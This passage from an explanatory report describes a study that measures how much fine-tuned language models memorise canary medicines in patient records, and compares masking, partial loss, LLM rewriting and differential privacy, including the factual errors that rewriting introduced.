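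### Rewriting whole records

Masking and replacement change the fields that a detector recognises. In rewriting, a language model produces a new version of the whole text, which can also change an unusual illness or a revealing turn of phrase. An October 2026 study by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared rewriting with masking and with two changes to the training method.

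The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more as canaries. Each canary record listed an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib", that no other patient took. They inserted the canaries between one and 64 times and fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b. Then they gave each model the original record up to the medicine's name and compared the name's probability with those of 6,300 other invented names. The highest possible exposure was 12.62 bits.

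| Training | Exposure, Qwen | Ranked first, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Masked with Privacy Filter | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| A quarter of tokens left out of the loss | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 to hide rare details | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
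| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B to hide rare details | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Masking made almost no difference, but the secret had stayed in the text because medicines are not among the eight categories that Privacy Filter looks for. In a sample record, the filter replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but left the date of birth and the whole medical history unchanged. The result therefore shows how well a model can memorise the rest of a masked record, which the AUC of 0.82 in the court cases had only suggested. It is not evidence that masking fails on the details the filter finds.

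After training on masked records, Qwen produced the medicine 7 per cent of the time when the record had appeared once and 94 per cent when it had appeared 64 times. After training on the original records, the figures were 16 and 99 per cent.

The Goldfish method, which leaves a quarter of the tokens out of the loss, helped only a little. It picks those tokens by a fixed rule, regardless of which are sensitive. The name of an invented medicine spans several tokens, so the model usually still trained on some of them. The experiment does not show what would happen if training skipped the entire name.

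An ordinary rewrite by GPT-5.5 reduced exposure in Qwen by almost half, which is surprising because GPT-5.5 was instructed to preserve every medical fact. In the published sample, the rewritten record still contains the patient's name, social security number and invented medicine. Part of the reduction may be due to the test, which used prompts in the original wording rather than the rewritten wording the models had trained on. An attacker who used the rewritten wording might do better.

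The stronger instruction was to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible invented one. With GPT-5.5, this brought exposure close to the level of differential privacy, and the fine-tuned models predicted new records nearly as well as models trained on the originals. Differential privacy reduced accuracy considerably more. However, rewriting does not guarantee privacy. Most of the medicines were as improbable as if the model had never trained on the records, but one that had been in 16 copies came up 0.5 per cent of the time because the rewriter had failed to replace it at least once.

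Rewriting can also introduce factual errors. In the same sample record, GPT-5.5 changed the patient's age from 29 to 42 and replaced a history of heart bypass surgery with a less invasive procedure. Qwen's version turned a normal pregnancy into an ectopic one, which is dangerous. Such errors matter much more for a model that suggests treatments than for one that learns how records are laid out, where they may hardly matter. A model can predict the next medicine in a list well without having learned correct medicine. A false diagnosis is also harder to spot than a placeholder, which shows that something is missing.

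Developers can estimate how much a model will leak before training it. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6, compare the original and rewritten records, and its privacy ratings closely matched the leaks they later measured in Qwen (a correlation of 0.89). However, the rewrites it rated highest for quality tended to produce less accurate models (a correlation of −0.64).

Ochs and Habernal warn that sending private text to an outside provider to be cleaned discloses it to that provider. A hospital could avoid this by running a smaller model on its own machines. But in the fine-tuned Qwen model, the invented medicine still ranked first for 24 per cent of the canaries when Qwen3.5-4B did the rewriting with the stronger instruction, compared with 5 per cent when GPT-5.5 did it.
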